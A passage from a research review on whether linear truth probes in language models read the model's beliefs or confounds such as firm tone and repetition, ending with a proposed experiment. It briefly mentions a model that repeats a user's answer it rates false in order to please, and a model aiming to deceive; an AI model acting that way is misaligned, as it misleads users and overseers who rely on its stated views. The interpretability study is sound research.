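Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth. The second and third rows don't separate these two explanations, because a good truth probe's score should also rise when an answer becomes right and fall when it becomes wrong. The evidence for Tran's reading comes from the first row, where the probe score rose a lot even though the answers were still wrong and the model's own assessment hardly moved. The score rose about as much (0.40) when the model repeated its answer word for word. A confound would produce this pattern, but the confound here is repetition or persistence, not tone.

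In the third row, the model adopted the user's wrong answer but, when asked, gave that answer a much lower probability of being true. After these attempts at persuasion, the model's own assessment still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, while the probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.65. A researcher who looked only at the new answers would have overestimated how often the model changed its mind.

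The rise on persistent errors may not occur in all models. On questions outside the probe's training data, it was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up in the other four models. Overfitting could explain why the rise had first seemed to occur in every model. A probe that has memorised its training questions scores the wrong first answers near zero, so almost any change in the activations will raise those scores. The study is also exploratory. Tran preregistered two hypotheses about the probe and the model's stated confidence, and neither passed its test.

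### Relevant and irrelevant context

A model that revises its views should respond to relevant information and ignore the rest. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth probes show this pattern in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave Llama-2 and OLMo models a conclusion, either alone or after a relevant premise. For instance, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there support the conclusion that New York's shortest days are in December.

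In Llama-2-7B, a difference-in-means probe trained on science questions without premises gave conclusions an average probability of 0.49. Supporting premises raised this to 0.71, and premises that contradicted the conclusion lowered it to 0.31. These shifts are consistent with the model revising its judgment, but unrelated premises moved the score 79% as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved it 68% as much. When the training data included premises, these figures fell to 61% and 51%, which is still a lot for text that has no bearing on the conclusion.

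The probe's score therefore seems to reflect both real inference and irrelevant changes in the text. If the score rose after a confident claim, a researcher could not tell how much each contributed.

Schouten and colleagues also labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the prompt. A model could accept the label or rely on its own view of the premise. In its later layers, instruction-tuned OLMo was more sensitive to the label than the base version was. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own judgement. If so, chat models may also respond more to how firmly someone asserts a claim, but the study did not vary firmness.

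They then shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for a premise towards "false". This lowered the probe's score for conclusions the premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised it for conclusions the premise contradicted. This is evidence that the direction plays a part in how the model draws inferences. However, they measured the effect along the same direction in which they had shifted the activations, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

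The truth direction may also depend on context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth directions with and without context in four models and found that the two were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle ones. A probe trained on isolated statements may therefore misread an early layer when any text comes before the statement.

Long conversations can greatly change a model's representations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that this also happens when a model only processes a script that a different model wrote, so the model doesn't have to argue itself into a new position. Its representations may be adapting to the kind of conversation it is in, which could be a change of belief or something closer to role-play.

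### What would make a probe's reading a belief?

Whether a change in a probe's output shows that a model has changed its mind depends on what counts as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for a representation to count as a belief, which grew out of their earlier criticism of truth probes.

That criticism was partly empirical. A type of probe that had scored over 80% on common facts scored only between 40% and 60% on negated versions of such facts, even when the training data included other negated sentences. The criticism was also conceptual, because researchers can label only settled, uncontroversial claims, and for these, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. Methods that look for logical consistency instead of using labels have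 the same problem, as Farquhar and colleagues also argued.

The work on negation by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues answers the empirical part of this question fairly well. *How High Is 0.6?* adds another case in which wording can't explain a probe's success. A text-only baseline trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish words, while probes trained on the same comparisons reached 0.97 for both sizes of LLaMA-2.

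The conceptual part is harder to answer because each new kind of test statement rules out only some of the properties a probe might detect instead of truth, and there is no complete list of these properties. Testing on negated statements or new subjects doesn't rule out tone, because all these statements are worded about equally firmly.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the more radical objection that, because language models only predict the next word, they have no beliefs for a probe to read. They argue that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal, and that tracking the truth may be a useful way to predict text. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and still produced people who often track the truth. They leave open whether any particular model has beliefs.

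Their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and each has different implications for a probe that responds to tone.

To be accurate, a probe should be right about things the model can be expected to know. It can meet this standard even if it responds to tone, as long as truth affects its score much more. If the probe scores a falsehood as true just after someone has firmly asserted it, the error is less clear evidence against the probe, because the model may have come to accept the falsehood.

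**Coherence** means that the probe's scores should be logically consistent and shouldn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A probe that reads only tone fails badly because it gives the same high score to "Canberra is definitely the capital" and "Canberra is definitely not the capital", which can't both be true. A probe that reads both truth and tone ranks this pair correctly, but it still scores "Canberra is definitely the capital" above "Canberra is the capital".

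That looks like a failure of coherence too, but the tone-as-evidence account offers a defence. Coherence applies to beliefs held at one time, on the same evidence. Someone who hears a firm speaker has different evidence from someone who hears a hesitant one. On the standard Bayesian view, a person who learns *E* should move from the old probability of a claim *H* to

*P*₁(*H*) = *P*₀(*H* | *E*)

If *E* includes how sure the speaker sounded, consistency may require a different score. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this rule but don't make it a fifth condition, because they think it is too early to say how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation.

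**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. A tone effect that is the same in every subject doesn't violate this condition, but it would be suspicious, because confident wording should count for more from a doctor talking about medicine than from a stranger guessing at trivia.

Under the **use** condition, the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. This condition comes closest to separating the two accounts, because the score of a probe that only detects tone could change without affecting what the model says next. Marks and Tegmark's steering results show that some truth directions affect a model's verdicts, but not that the shift caused by a firm tone does.

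Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to test because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently. Similarly, a model in Tran's conversations that aimed to please the user could repeat an answer it rated as false.

### An experiment that would decide

The studies above each supply part of the answer. Du and colleagues varied tone and recorded later answers but used no probe, while Tran used a probe but barely varied tone. No published study appears to have combined the two in the following way:

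1. Write a short conversation in which a speaker makes a claim with hedged, plain or firm wording. Use some claims the model is sure about and some it is unsure about.
2. After each version, add the same neutral sentence, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and read the probe at its full stop.
3. In a separate copy of the conversation, leave out the neutral sentence and ask the model whether Canberra is the capital. In another copy, ask about Sydney.
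4. Compare how far the wording moves the probe with how far it moves the answers.

Reading the probe on a neutral sentence keeps the words at that point the same, so any difference in the probe's output must come from the earlier wording. That difference could still be a trace of the tone itself, so a second measure is necessary.

Asking a question in a copy of the conversation keeps the question from influencing the reading. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses this technique to follow a model's views during an attempt to persuade it. It adds a yes-or-no question to the copy and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Most answers were nearly certain, with 83.3% of the readings having an absolute value above 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1. An experiment on tone should therefore record log-odds, which make small changes in near-certain answers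 visible.

The size of the change also depends on how the question is asked. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single probability, the average movement fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen3-8B and from 20.0 to 6.3 for OLMo-2, but only from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking in only one way is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has changed its mind. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) verifies each change in a stated belief with a second, implicit check, which would help identify a model that is only going along with the speaker.

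Two more variations would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the prompt explains that a coin toss decided the wording, so that tone is no evidence of anything. In the other, the speaker uses the same firm or hedged tone about an unrelated subject. The two accounts then predict different effects of firm wording:

| Variation | If the model revises its view | If the probe is confounded |
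|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speaker | Probe and answers both rise | Only the probe rises |
| A coin toss chose the wording | Neither rises | Only the probe rises |
| Firm claim about an unrelated subject | Little or no change in either | Only the probe rises, if traces of tone persist |

The coin-toss prediction assumes that the model reasons well. A model that is easily swayed by confident wording might raise its answers anyway, as some of the judge models would probably have done. If the probe's score rose with those answers, the probe would still be reading the model correctly.

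A change of context can also shift every score by the same amount. Sturgeon and colleagues found this shift when they moved their truth probe from plain text to a chat format, although the probe's direction still separated true from false statements. The researcher should therefore also record the scores of unrelated true and false sentences in each version of the conversation, and subtract any shift they share.

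The probe's rise may well be part revision and part confound, and a researcher could estimate the share of each. The researcher would first change the model's view with evidence that involves no difference in tone, such as a plain sentence from an atlas. Suppose this raises the log-odds of the model's answer by 2 and the probe's score by 1, a ratio of one half. If firm wording then raises the log-odds by 0.6 and the probe's score by 0.9, revision accounts for 0.3 of the probe's rise, and the other 0.6, or two thirds, would be confound. This estimate assumes that the probe's score rises in proportion to the log-odds, which the researcher can check with stronger and weaker evidence.

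If the probe's score and the model's answers shift together, that is still only a correlation, because tone could affect each separately. To test for this, a researcher can take the activations from the firm version, remove the part of the shift caused by firm wording that lies along the truth direction, and let the model answer. If this reduces the effect of firm wording on the answer much more than removing an equally large shift in a random direction does, the model was using the information the probe measures.
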